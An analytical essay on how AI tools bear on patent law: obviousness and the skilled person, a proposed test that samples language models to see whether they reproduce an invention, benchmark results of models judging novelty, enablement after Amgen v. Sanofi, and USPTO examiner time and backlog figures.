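The court did not mention AI research tools when it discussed analogous art. The patent involves facial recognition, but as the subject of the invention, not as a tool the skilled person uses. A future challenger could still use the same test to argue that skilled people now search with AI and reasonably look in more distant fields. McDavit (2026), in *The ‘Captain Obvious’ Approach*, contrasts the decision with the everyday meaning of "obvious", apparent to all. A broad definition of the problem already lets challengers bring in more documents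 after the fact, and AI searching would add to them.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled in January 2025 that only a human can be an inventor under Japanese patent law. Sekiguchi (2025) wrote in *Japan's AI inventorship bar leaves inventive step issues unsettled* that the skilled-person standard would determine how much human ingenuity still counts.

The Japan Patent Office revised its examination guidelines on 25 June 2026, for examinations from 1 July. Goto and Yasuda, of a Japanese law firm, summarised the changes in an August newsletter. The revision clarifies how to treat *obstructive factors* when assessing inventive step. These are reasons why a skilled person would have avoided a change or combination. Examiners must weigh the strength of such a factor with everything else, so its presence does not automatically establish an inventive step. They must take the viewpoint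 of a skilled person at the filing date, not that of the earlier document's inventor. The summary lists no change concerning AI, but the revision could still matter in an AI case because an applicant will have to explain how strongly the prior art discouraged the invention.

### Choosing among 10,000 catalysts

Suppose a chemical company wants a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into methanol at a lower temperature. The candidates in the literature are 25 metals, 20 supporting materials and 20 additives, which make 10,000 combinations. Twenty of them would work well enough to sell, but nobody knows which. Testing a combination costs $2,000, and the company's laboratory can test four a week. The company finds one of the twenty and applies for a patent on it.

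Testing all 10,000 candidates by hand would take about 48 years and cost $20 million. If chemists in the field had a model that ranked them overnight, they would need to test only the top of the list, though the result would depend on the model's accuracy.

| Method | Catalysts tested | Expected to work | Chance that a given one works | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 25 weeks |
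| Weak model | 100 | 1 | 1% | 25 weeks |
| Good model | 100 | 12 | 12% | 25 weeks |
| Very accurate model | 10 | 8 | 80% | 2.5 weeks |

A real chemist would do better than random choice, so the first row understates what people can do by hand. The *KSR* conditions apply as follows.

**A need or market pressure.** Cheaper methanol is worth money with or without AI, so this condition is met either way.

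**A finite number of identified solutions.** In *Ortho-McNeil v. Mylan* (2008), the Federal Circuit read *KSR* to mean a number of options that is "small or easily traversed." Ten thousand candidates that would take 48 years to test do not meet that standard. In *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007), the court found a particular salt of a blood-pressure drug obvious when chemists had 53 acceptable options and good reason to narrow them to a few. A ranking that produces 100 candidates overnight brings the case much closer to *Pfizer*. Liza Vertinsky, whose work Nakayama cites, argues that AI will make more inventions obvious to try in this way.

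But even a weak model can produce a short list. The weak model's list is as short as the good model's but contains one working catalyst instead of twelve. If AI use becomes normal, a court will therefore learn very little from the list's length, and more will depend on whether chemists had reason to trust the list.

**Predictable solutions and a reasonable expectation of success.** In *In re O'Farrell* (1988), the Federal Circuit explained that an invention is not obvious merely because someone could have tried each of numerous choices, if the prior art gave no direction about which would succeed. The weak model gives hardly any direction, but the very accurate one gives so much that a patent on a catalyst near the top of its list would be difficult to defend.

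The case with the good model is hard to decide because the claimed catalyst had only a 12 per cent chance of working, yet a chemist who tested the whole list was almost certain to find one that worked. A court that looks at the single catalyst should find no reasonable expectation of success, while one that looks at the programme of tests might find the result routine. The Supreme Court did not say in *KSR* which approach to use. The first fits the claim, which is to one catalyst, but the second fits the purpose of the obviousness rule, since the public would soon have had a suitable catalyst anyway, at a cost of about $200,000.

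**Ordinary creativity.** The calculation takes the list of 10,000 as given. If the company's chemist added a twenty-first additive that nobody had thought relevant, a model restricted to the original list could not have ranked the resulting catalyst. A more open-ended model might have proposed the additive, but the challenger would need evidence that the ordinary tools of the time did so.

Other facts could change the result. If the good model was accurate because of 3,000 of the company's own unpublished measurements, competitors with the same software might have had only the weak model, and the skilled person should be assumed to have no better tools than they had. The model may also predict activity but not durability. If the claimed catalyst unexpectedly lasts ten times as long as similar ones, the company can offer that as objective evidence against obviousness.

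The EPO might be stricter about the good model's list. Its appeal boards require less confidence of success in "try and see" situations, where the prior art already points to certain candidates and routine tests would show whether they work. A company could answer that the published literature pointed to 10,000 combinations and only the model reduced them to 100.

In Japan, the pyrimidine decision requires a reason to choose a particular option when a document covers an enormous number of them. Nakayama reports suggestions that courts may have to reconsider this approach, because a number that is enormous for a person may not be enormous for AI. A high ranking could supply the reason to choose an option if chemists ordinarily used the model and trusted it. If the same model had ranked the claimed catalyst 7,400th, the company could argue that chemists' ordinary tools would have led them away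 from its invention, but only if the office accepts a model's output as evidence.

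## Using an AI model to test whether an invention is obvious

If the skilled person uses AI, an examiner could run the same AI and see whether it produces the invention. Ryan Abbott, who would eventually replace the skilled person with a machine, suggested a test of this kind: an invention would be obvious if standard machines could reproduce it with sufficient ease. An experiment would then replace an argument about what an imaginary person would have done. For the bottle cap filed on 3 March 2025, it would have five steps:

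1. Choose a model that packaging engineers ordinarily used, trained only on material from before 3 March 2025.
2. Write a prompt that states the problem the cap solves.
3. Sample *n* answers, each in a fresh conversation.
4. Count the answers that contain every element of the claim.
5. Call the claim obvious if the count reaches a set number.

The answers would only be evidence of what an engineer with that model could have come up with. They would not be prior art, because the model would produce them after the filing date.

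### How many answers to sample

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Suppose each answer has a probability p of containing every element of the claim, and a single match is enough to make the claim obvious. The probability of that verdict after n answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of a match in each answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
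|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Generating 1,000 answers costs $13 at the earlier estimate of 1.3 cents per text. A challenger can therefore keep sampling until an answer matches the invention, while a patent owner who stops at ten answers will usually find no match.

A better rule would estimate p and compare it with a threshold. If 3 of 100 answers match, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p is about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. If 30 of 1,000 match, the interval narrows to about 2.0 to 4.3 per cent. Under this rule, more sampling would make the estimate more precise without favouring either side.

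But patent law doesn't specify whether the threshold should be 1, 10 or 50 per cent. It might depend on how hard the answers are to check. An engineer who received 100 designs, three of which matched the later claim, would have had to find those three without seeing the claim. If the engineer could sort the good designs from the bad in a few days with a 3D printer, 3 per cent might be plenty. For a drug, where each candidate takes months to test, 3 per cent would be very little.

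The match rate also depends on how much detail the claim contains. If a claim has five features and the model includes each one independently half the time, 3.1 per cent of answers contain all five. If the applicant then specifies that the strap is blue, and one answer in ten has a blue strap, the rate falls to 0.3 per cent, although nobody would call the colour inventive. An examiner could leave out routine details, but deciding which details are routine is much of what the test was meant to determine.

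The count of matching answers can also be wrong. If the person or program comparing answers with the claim wrongly reports a match 2 per cent of the time, there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one reported match among 100 answers that do not match the claim.

### Stating the problem without the solution

A prompt can contain the invention, as in "Make a strap and a slit disc from one piece of rubber, so that bending the strap opens the slit", which would get a match nearly every time. "Improve this sports bottle" might never get one. A prompt between these extremes might ask for a cap that stays attached, doesn't drip and lets out pressure before anyone drinks. It names none of the parts, but it identifies pressure as a problem to solve.

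In *Omeprazole*, the invention was recognizing that the ordinary coating degrades the drug. Once the prompt includes that information, putting a layer between the coating and the drug is an easy answer.

The EPO tells its examiners to state the technical problem without pointers to the solution. The same rule would suit prompts to an AI model, though people would still disagree about what counts as a pointer. American law gives a challenger more problems to choose from, because under *KSR* any need or problem known in the field can be a reason to combine known elements. The challenger could prompt the model with many problems and report only the one whose result best supported their case.

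The wording of the prompt can matter more than the number of answers sampled. Suppose that eight out of ten reasonable prompts never produce the cap and the other two produce it 15 per cent of the time, for an average of 3 per cent. A party that samples 10,000 answers from a single prompt will report either zero or about 15 per cent, and the large sample will make that figure look far more certain than it is.

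### Finding a model that has not seen the invention

If a model was trained after a patent was published, its training data may include the patent itself, reviews of the product and descriptions of rivals' copies. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge does not remove that knowledge. An appendix to Perritt's article reproduces Claude's assessments of whether William Shockley's field-effect and junction transistors were obvious. Claude's training data presumably includes decades of textbooks on why transistors work, so its assessments are poor evidence of how the designs looked to a physicist in the 1940s.

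Researchers can train a model only on older documents. In *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models*, Lee (2022) trained the PatentGPT-J models on American patents from 1976 to 2020 and tested them on claims from patents granted in early 2022. This kept the test patents out of the training data, but an obviousness test would need a cut-off before the patents' filing dates. Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) report in *PEDANTIC*, a dataset about unclear claims, an average of 26 months from filing to a final outcome. A typical patent in Lee's test was therefore filed around the end of 2019, and the training data included a further year of patents. Some of those may have described the same inventions, because American applicants often file follow-up applications that reuse an earlier text.

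Two models with the same cut-off can also give different results. One might produce the cap in 3 per cent of its answers and the other in none. A panel of five models would show the spread, but models share much of their training data, so agreement among the five would not count as five independent results. AI agents, which plan their own research, add another source of variation. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) describes how two people who ask the same agent about climate policy might get reports based on different literatures, one economic and one political.

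### Why likely wording is not an obvious invention

Lee also raised an older and simpler idea, which needs no sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole claim:

P(claim) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Lee asked whether text that a patent-trained model finds probable might count as obvious, and left the question open for legal scholars.

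The experiments measured how many keystrokes an autocomplete tool would save someone typing a real claim. The typist pressed one key if the next token was the model's first choice, two if it was the second, and so on up to ten. If the token wasn't among the top ten choices, the typist had to spell it out. On 500 claims, the tool saved between 36.0 and 56.8 per cent of keystrokes. The best model had 456 million parameters, and one about thirteen times larger did slightly worse, at 56.2 per cent.

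One of Lee's examples shows why such scores are a bad guide to obviousness. In a claim to a cooling system for an off-road vehicle, the next word was "duct", which the model ranked first with a probability of 22 per cent. When the model generated the next word itself, it happened to pick "conduit", which it had ranked fifth. An engineer would understand both words to mean the same part, but the model gave them different probabilities.

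Unfamiliar language also lowers the score. On a passage about English-speaking unicorns, the best of Lee's models saved only 18.2 per cent of keystrokes, because the models were trained only on patents. An obvious invention described in unusual words could therefore look inventive. The test could just as easily miss an inventive feature that needs only ordinary words, such as the bottle cap's best feature, a strap and disc in one piece of rubber.

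The method also builds in hindsight, because the model predicts each word from the inventor's own text up to that point. "Rubber" is easy to guess after "a strap and a disc formed from a single piece of", but those words already contain the inventor's important choice.

### How models compare with examiners and appeal boards

The reproduction test avoids these problems if it compares ideas instead of words. Someone then has to decide whether an answer contains every element of the claim, which is the same task as deciding whether a document anticipates the claim. Benchmarks built from patent office records test how well models do this and whether they could judge obviousness directly. Perritt thinks models such as Claude are already close to an examiner's level at obviousness analysis and gives worked examples, but larger tests show weaker performance.

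*Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025), a study sponsored by the Japan Patent Office, used 3,975 American computing applications. In each one, examiners had rejected a claim for lack of novelty and later accepted an amended version, so the study treated the original claim as not novel and the amended claim as novel. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) gave models 2,884 claims with passages from the prior art and asked them whether each claim lacked novelty, was obvious or was allowable.

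In *PILOT-Bench*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the results of about 15,000 appeals against American examiners' rejections. They removed the appeal board's reasoning, leaving only the two sides' arguments. In *Novel or Not?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to reproducing an examiner's job. Their models had to search more than a million patents and 52,000 papers, choose the relevant ones and write the first decision on each of 1,000 applications.

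| Study | What the model decided | Score to beat | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikoma and Mitamura | Novel or not, from the claim alone | 50% (chance) | 72.9% |
| Ikoma and Mitamura | Novel or not, with the cited passages | 50% (chance) | 62.4% |
| Lim and colleagues | Not new, obvious or allowable | 32.3 (chance) | 45.4, or 51.7 after training on similar cases |
| Jang and colleagues | Result of an appeal, in six categories | About 54% (nearly always the same answer) | 60.2% |
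| Wang and colleagues | First decision, after a search | Not given in the main results | 87.6% |

Ikoma and Mitamura's models did better without the prior art, even though judging novelty requires it. The models may have relied on the length of the claims. Amended claims averaged 216 words, compared with 112 for the originals, and the researchers seem to have evened out the lengths only in the training and validation data. The task was also hard for one of the two researchers, who got 13 of 20 examples right from the claim alone and 12 with the cited passages.

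*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in 3,658 claims from EPO records. Classifiers trained on the data relied on the shortcuts. General language models without that training did about as well on 278 claims selected to defeat the shortcuts as on the ordinary test. This is encouraging for the counting step of a reproduction test, although all the claims came from computing and related fields.

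Models that did have the prior art typically erred by calling too many claims novel. Ikoma and Mitamura's best model correctly identified 92 per cent of the novel claims but only 33 per cent of the claims that were not novel. It missed what a passage implied but did not state. It also failed to recognise that a particular kind of computer instruction in an earlier document was an example of the broader kind in the claim. A program with these weaknesses would miss real matches in a reproduction test.

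Obviousness was harder still. GPT-4o did fairly well at picking out the relevant paragraph in Lim and colleagues' study, scoring 63.3 against 27.1 for random choice. But when it had to judge the claim, it mostly answered "obvious" if asked for an immediate answer and mostly "allowable" if asked to reason first. Anyone who used it to settle a dispute could choose the verdict by choosing the prompt. (The dataset may explain some of the low scores. Examiners do not cite passages against claims they allow, so the researchers paired those claims with passages cited against other claims.)

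On the appeals, the models did barely better than a constant guess. The best reached 60 per cent accuracy, while another reached 54 per cent with a pattern of scores that suggests it gave nearly every case the same answer. Adding the text of the claims cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 50 to 30 per cent. Appeals are probably harder than ordinary examinations because they are the cases on which applicant and examiner could not agree. These appeals also covered every ground of rejection, not only obviousness.

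Those three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Wang and colleagues tested several from 2026. Qwen3.6-27B scored 87.6 per cent on first decisions, but most of these are rejections, so a program that rejected everything might also score well. The model relied on only 19.5 per cent of the documents that the examiners had cited. Claude Opus 5 relied on the most, 32.4 per cent, although its searches had returned 48.7 per cent. Some of the other documents the models used may have been just as good. Still, if a model reaches the right decision from the wrong documents, its analysis is of little use in a dispute, where the other side can attack the reasons.

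*PatRe* (2026) found a similar weakness in the decisions that models write. The models often used standard legal phrases instead of properly comparing the invention's functions with those of the prior art. They were noticeably better at finding flaws in an examiner's rejection.

None of these studies tested whether a model could reproduce an invention from a statement of the problem. Researchers still need to run this test on claims that courts have already found obvious or not obvious, using models trained before the filing dates.

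### What a result could prove in a dispute

Suppose a challenger shows that a model in common use before March 2025 proposed the claimed bottle cap in 40 out of 100 answers to a neutral statement of the problem. That would be good evidence that packaging engineers would have thought of the cap, though not that they would have expected it to work. A result of zero would help the patent owner much less, because the model might be bad at mechanical design or the claim might contain trivial details. The owner could make a stronger case by showing that even a newer model, trained on the published patent, rarely proposes the cap, since the cap was then probably not the natural answer to the problem.

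Each side would pick the prompts and runs that suited it. A court could limit this by making the parties agree on the model, the number of answers and the rules for counting matches before the test, and disclose every answer afterwards. An engineer who has not seen the claim could write the prompts. Even so, a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a granted patent in an American court, and a match rate would seldom be enough without supporting documents.

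The test can be much rougher if examiners use it as a screening aid. If a model proposes a one-piece strap and disc even three times in 100, the examiner has a reason to look for an earlier document that shows one. The rejection would be based on that document, so it would matter less whether the model had seen the patent or how many answers the examiner had sampled. A false match would waste some search time, and finding nothing would leave the examiner in the same position as before.

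A fixed threshold would be the worst use of the test. Even if the patent office could preserve the old models it needed, applicants could run the test before filing. If a claim's match rate was too high, the applicant could add details such as a blue strap, a ribbed edge or a particular thickness of rubber until the rate fell below the threshold, without inventing anything more.

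## What a more capable skilled person does to disclosure and claim scope

A patent examiner asks whether the skilled person would have found the invention obvious, and whether that person, after reading the application, could make and use everything it claims. If AI makes the skilled person more capable, more inventions become obvious and patents become harder to get. But a more capable reader can also do more with the same text, which could justify broader claims.

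The bottle-cap designer's application might describe a strap and disc moulded from one grade of silicone. A claim to the same part in any elastic material is probably enabled, because a packaging engineer can predict which other rubbers will bend and seal. A chemist who has made one drug can rarely claim every compound with the same effect, since a small change to the molecule may destroy that effect. *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the USPTO's examination manual, states that the more predictable the field is, the less the applicant has to explain. Software that reliably predicted chemical behaviour would therefore reduce how much a chemist has to explain to support a broad claim.

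### How much testing a patent may leave to its readers

A patent may leave its readers some experiments to do, but not *undue experimentation*. In *In re Wands* (1988), the Federal Circuit listed eight factors for deciding where the limit lies:

- the breadth of the claims;
- the nature of the invention;
- the state of the prior art;
- the level of ordinary skill;
- the predictability of the field;
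- the amount of direction the inventor gives;
- whether there are working examples;
- the quantity of experimentation needed.

AI could change the third, fourth, fifth and last of these factors even if the applicant's disclosure stays the same. High cost alone doesn't make a disclosure inadequate. In *United States v. Telectronics* (1988), the Federal Circuit found a patent's disclosure sufficient even though readers might have needed studies costing about $50,000 and lasting six to twelve months.

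*Wands* was about antibodies, proteins the immune system makes to attach to foreign substances. The applicants claimed a test for hepatitis B that used a certain kind of antibody, which readers had to find by producing and screening candidates. The court found the claims enabled because the methods were well known and the applicants had carried out the whole procedure three times, obtaining at least one suitable antibody each time.

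### Twenty-six antibodies and a claim to millions

The Supreme Court case *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking PCSK9, a protein that destroys the receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood. Amgen and Sanofi each developed such a drug and patented its antibody by amino-acid sequence. In 2014, Amgen obtained two more patents, which claimed every antibody that attaches to particular places on PCSK9 and blocks it from reaching the receptors, whatever the antibody's sequence. Amgen sued Sanofi for infringing the 2014 patents.

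Amgen had disclosed the sequences of 26 antibodies that attached to the right place on PCSK9 and blocked it, but its claims covered at least millions of candidates. It offered two methods for finding the others. Its "roadmap" told scientists to generate a range of antibodies, then test which ones attached to PCSK9, which of those attached in the right place, and which of those blocked it. The other method, "conservative substitution", was to take an antibody that worked, replace some amino acids with similar ones, and test the result.

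A unanimous Court held the claims invalid. It called the two methods "little more than two research assignments" and borrowed an analogy from a group of law professors: someone who has found 26 combinations that open a lock with 100 tumblers cannot claim all the others by telling people to try settings at random and write down the ones that work.

The Court still allowed that a few examples may support a broad claim if the inventor also discloses a general quality that makes the members of the class work. It took this from an 1895 case in which two inventors, who had made a lamp with a carbonised-paper filament, claimed all fibrous and textile materials. Most such materials failed, and Thomas Edison had to test many before finding a suitable bamboo, with no guidance from the paper lamp about which to choose.

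Later the same year, in *Baxalta v. Genentech*, the Federal Circuit rejected a similar claim supported by 11 antibodies. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) tell examiners to keep using the *Wands* factors in every field, because the Federal Circuit saw no conflict between *Wands* and *Amgen*.

### Whether cheap automated screening would have saved the claims

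Suppose one candidate antibody in a hundred works and each laboratory test costs $500. A robotic laboratory might cut that to $5. A predictive model might instead choose candidates so well that nine in ten work, with each test still costing $500.

| Method | Candidates that work | Cost per test | Average cost of finding one that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 1% | $500 | $50,000 |
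| Automated screening | 1% | $5 | $500 |
| Predictive model, ordinary tests | 90% | $500 | $556 |

The robot is slightly cheaper than the model, but the model would help Amgen more. With the robot, scientists still don't know which antibodies will work until they try them. Ocean Tomo quotes a commentary that gives a strict reading of *Amgen*, under which trial-and-error screening fails the enablement requirement "no matter how routine" it is.

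That reading probably goes too far. The Supreme Court allowed a reasonable amount of testing, and the USPTO's manual still allows a considerable amount if it is routine. The Court also agreed with Amgen that enablement is not measured by the time needed to make every member of a class. But if the claims failed for some reason other than the time it would take to screen millions of antibodies, faster screening does not obviously save them. In *Baxalta*, the Federal Circuit described random trial and error "without more" as unreasonable experimentation, and having a robot do the trial and error does not by itself add anything more.

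Prediction bears on the reason for the Court's decision, which relied on evidence that scientists could not always foresee what changing one amino acid would do. The Court quoted Amgen's own expert, who said that working out a protein's shape from its sequence was "still not possible" and would win somebody a Nobel Prize. The year after the decision, two of AlphaFold's developers shared the chemistry prize for predicting protein structures. But predicting an antibody's shape does not show whether it will attach to PCSK9 in the right place, and the Court noted that some antibodies attach without blocking.

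The model would also have to cover the whole class. Suppose a million antibodies would work, and a model trained on Amgen's 26 can reliably identify 50,000 that resemble them. Even if nine in ten of its suggestions work, it would find only 5 per cent of what Amgen claimed. A claim to the 50,000, defined by the features they share, would be much easier to defend.

The applicant benefits only from tools that existed on the filing date. According to the USPTO's manual, a text that was inadequate when filed in 1990 might have been adequate if filed in 1996, but later advances cannot repair the 1990 application.

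Readers must also be able to get the tools. If an applicant's private model is the only way to find the other antibodies, the application has to supply an adequate substitute. Biologists can deposit a rare microorganism in a public collection when a written description would not let others obtain it, but the deposit rules cover only biological material, so they don't extend to trained models. The law firm Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) warns that "the model said so" is not a teaching. The warning matters mainly for claims to a class. For a single compound, the application must teach a chemist how to make and use it but need not explain why a model chose it.

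### The antibody case with and without a model

The skilled person has only the prior art when obviousness is assessed, but also has the patent, including its 26 sequences, when enablement is assessed. A model's effect on Amgen's position therefore depends on whether the model needs those sequences. The table assumes the public already knew that blocking PCSK9 lowers cholesterol.

| Ordinary tools on the filing date | Claim to one antibody by its sequence | Claim to the whole class |
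|---|---|---|
| Laboratory screening only | Probably not obvious | Not enabled |
| A model that works once it has the 26 sequences | Probably not obvious | Enabled as far as the model reaches |
| A model that works from the shape of PCSK9 alone | Possibly obvious | Enabled as far as the model reaches, but probably obvious |

AI helps the patent owner only in the middle row, where the patent supplies information that the field lacked and ordinary tools let readers extend it. In the last row, the field never needed Amgen's information. An applicant who argues that any competent scientist could have generated the rest of the class comes close to admitting that such a scientist could have done so before reading the patent.

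Broad claims are also more exposed to the first effect, because a claim is invalid if it covers even one thing that was known or obvious. A single earlier antibody with the right properties could invalidate the claim to the whole class but leave Amgen's patent on its own sequence intact. The claim to one sequence might also survive the scenario in the last row because the model might propose thousands of equally promising antibodies, with no reason to pick that one. As with the 10,000 catalysts, the result would depend on whether the court considered the individual candidate or the whole programme of tests.

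The EPO's guidelines already treat another antibody to a known target as obvious if scientists could get it by routine methods, even if nobody could have predicted its sequence, unless it has a surprising effect. A predictive model would therefore hurt applicants less in Europe than in the United States, where an unpredictable sequence has usually been enough to make an antibody non-obvious.

### Describing an invention as well as enabling it

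American law also has a *written description* requirement. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that the application itself must show that the inventor possessed the claimed invention on the filing date. A text that merely makes the invention obvious to its readers does not meet this requirement.

A better-equipped reader therefore does little to help a patent meet the written description requirement. Suppose a scientist gives Amgen's 26 sequences to a model, which proposes a twenty-seventh that works. The patent may have enabled the new antibody, but Amgen had not described it and may never have thought of it. To describe a class, the application must normally contain either a representative number of examples or structural features common to the members. A large number of examples isn't enough by itself. In *AbbVie v. Janssen* (2014), the patent owner had disclosed about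 300 antibodies but still lost, because they were closely related and the claim also covered a rival's very different antibody.

AI can help an applicant meet the requirement before filing. The applicant could use a model to find distant members of the class, test a good spread of them, and work out what they have in common, then include all of that in the application.

Written description might not have stopped Amgen if enablement had not. According to Saul Ewing's *Amgen v. Sanofi Ruling*, the jury rejected both of Sanofi's challenges, and the trial judge overturned the verdict on enablement only. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether 26 antibodies described the class.

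### Competitors who read a patent with AI

Since *Amgen*, a drug company can be fairly sure of a patent on the antibodies it has made, but much less sure of one on their relatives. Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, argued that this leaves room for a new kind of competitor, firms that can quickly analyse a published invention, then pursue related candidates and patents of their own. He called them "super-fast followers" in *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026), a podcast episode in November. He had warned in October, in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (Quinn, 2026), that AI could help produce new medicines but also weaken the economic foundation for discovering them.

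The technique is plausible. A patent application on a drug reveals the target, the structures that worked and often how well each one worked. Generative chemistry software can start from desired properties and propose molecules that should have them, a method that Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* calls "inverse design". A follower could ask the software for molecules outside the claims that have the same effect on the same target, then test the best suggestions.

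There is less evidence of harm, and nobody appears to have published a count of drugs that lost their market this way. Freilich and Rai wrote in *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* (March 2026) that public evidence about AI's effect on drug discovery was only beginning to emerge. Sequeira and Tsang, in *Emerging Legal Terrain*, cite a 2022 study in which AI-driven programmes reached the preclinical stage in about four years instead of five or six. Those figures are old and describe new programmes, not copies. The closest support is a BioCentury commentary, *If AI becomes table stakes, where is the differentiation?* (2026), which predicts that shared design tools will raise every company's baseline and perhaps crowd more companies onto the same targets.

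AI could shorten a company's lead over a follower that works from its published patent application. Suppose the company applies as soon as it has a candidate, the office publishes the application after 18 months, and the follower starts work that day. If the follower needs five years to find its own candidate, the company is six and a half years ahead. If AI cuts the five years to one, the lead falls to two and a half years. As long as the follower depends on the publication, the lead can't be shorter than 18 months.

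Broader claims would stop some competitors from selling close variants of a patented drug. They would also have let Amgen control Praluent, Sanofi's drug, although Sanofi had developed its own antibody. Drug companies disagree about whether that would be desirable. AbbVie and GSK supported Amgen in the Supreme Court, while Pfizer, Genentech and Eli Lilly supported Sanofi. Without a change in the law, a company can get some extra breadth by using AI to explore close variants of its drug and disclosing what it finds. Courts can also treat a product with only insubstantial differences as infringing, so changing one amino acid to avoid a patent is risky.

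**Later publication** would lengthen the lead. In the example, publishing after 30 months instead of 18 would add a year. Other researchers would also wait a year longer, and some would waste money repeating work. American law already lets applicants avoid publication before grant if they don't file abroad, but few drug companies would give up foreign patents for that. A company can also delay filing, at the risk that a rival files first. Goodwin suggests a smaller precaution: leaving out details of the model and its training data that readers don't need to make the compound.

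**Regulatory exclusivity** protects a biological drug only against copies that rely on its data. In the United States, regulators may not approve such a copy for twelve years. A follower with a different antibody runs its own trials, so the rule doesn't keep it out, and it would get its own twelve years of exclusivity.

The best reason to keep the concern in proportion is that **designing around** patents is ordinary. Competitors have always learned from patents what to avoid, and a second drug for the same condition gives patients a choice and puts pressure on prices. Several companies were already looking for PCSK9 antibodies in the mid-2000s, without today's tools. A competitor that finds a substitute molecule must also turn it into a medicine. *From Molecule to Medicine* (Quinn, December 2026) partly answers the earlier warnings by pointing out that some of the most consequential technical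 problems in drug development appear only as the work advances. A model may find a substitute molecule in a week, but that does not show whether the molecule will cause liver damage in the third year of trials.

The follower also has a harder time getting a patent, because the first company's application, once public, is prior art against everything the follower files afterwards. If ordinary chemists could use AI to find the related candidates, those candidates are probably obvious, and the follower may have to pay for trials without a patent on its compound. It could still get a patent if its drug had an unexpected advantage, such as working with half as many injections, but then patients would gain something from the second drug. Followers whose private models outperform the field's ordinary tools have the most to gain, since they can quickly find candidates that the law still treats as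 non-obvious.

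## Examiner time, backlog and AI search tools

An American patent examiner has about nineteen hours, on average, to decide whether an application deserves a patent. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, a 2017 study by the law professors Frakes and Wasserman, lists the tasks this includes: reading the application, searching for prior art, comparing it with the claims, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often talking to the applicant's lawyer.

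Bulk publication by machines lengthens the search, and assuming that the skilled person uses AI would lengthen the obviousness analysis. If an examiner needed two hours to establish which AI tools a field used on the filing date and how accurate they were, that would take up a tenth of the available time.

### How shorter hours affect grants

The office sets the hours by technical field and by the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15 per cent, on the theory that senior examiners work faster. Frakes and Wasserman give these allowances for one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex:

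| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

The allowances had hardly changed since 1976, except that the office added two hours to every application in 2010. The office has revised them since the study, so the proportions in the table matter more than the exact hours.

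The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner can't reject it without finding and explaining a reason, even if time runs out. Obviousness rejections take longest because the examiner must piece together several documents. One would therefore expect examiners with less time to grant more patents.

To test this, Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and matched them with staff lists obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then followed individual examiners through their promotions, using a regression of roughly this form:

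grant = examiner effect + year effect + grade effect + experience effect + error

The examiner effect removes fixed differences between strict and lenient examiners, and the year effect removes changes across the whole office. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promotion should not bring easier cases.

The same examiner granted patents 18.6 percentage points more often at pay grade GS-14 than at GS-7, an increase of about 28 per cent. The gap fell to 10.3 points when the researchers controlled for years of experience. Promoted examiners also found a smaller share of the cited prior art themselves and made fewer obviousness rejections.

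A promotion might change more than the hours. For example, examiners work with less supervision at the top two steps, but the grant rate rose at every step, so reduced supervision can't explain the whole rise. Owners of the additional patents were also less likely to obtain patents on the same inventions in Europe and Japan, which suggests that the additional patents were weaker. The effect may be smaller today, since the data end long before examiners had AI search.

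The researchers also argued that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). So if someone publishes a million texts to stop other people's patents, and the texts use up examiners' hours without giving them a usable document, more weak patents will get through.

### A backlog that falls slowly

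The backlog is the stock of applications still waiting for a first decision. It stood at 576,103 in 2020 and grew by almost 262,000 over the next four years, according to the USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the office's attempts to reduce it in a study of 5 November 2026. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* puts the backlog at about 838,000 in January 2025 and 756,000 in August 2026. The office's goal is to get below 599,000, which is about fourteen and a half months of new filings at the rate it expects for fiscal 2027. (American fiscal years end on 30 September.)

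The backlog fell by 82,000 in those 19 months, or about 4,300 a month. At that pace, the office would cut the remaining 157,000 in a little over 36 months and reach its goal around September 2029. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach it before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

Two more counts show that the pace has not been steady. *USPTO Update* (2025), a review by the law firm Sughrue Mion, gives 788,229 for September 2025, and a USPTO press release (2026) gives about 777,000 for early April 2026.

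| Date | Backlog | Average monthly fall since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 838,000 | |
| September 2025 | 788,000 | 6,200 |
| April 2026 | 777,000 | 1,600 |
| August 2026 | 756,000 | 5,200 |

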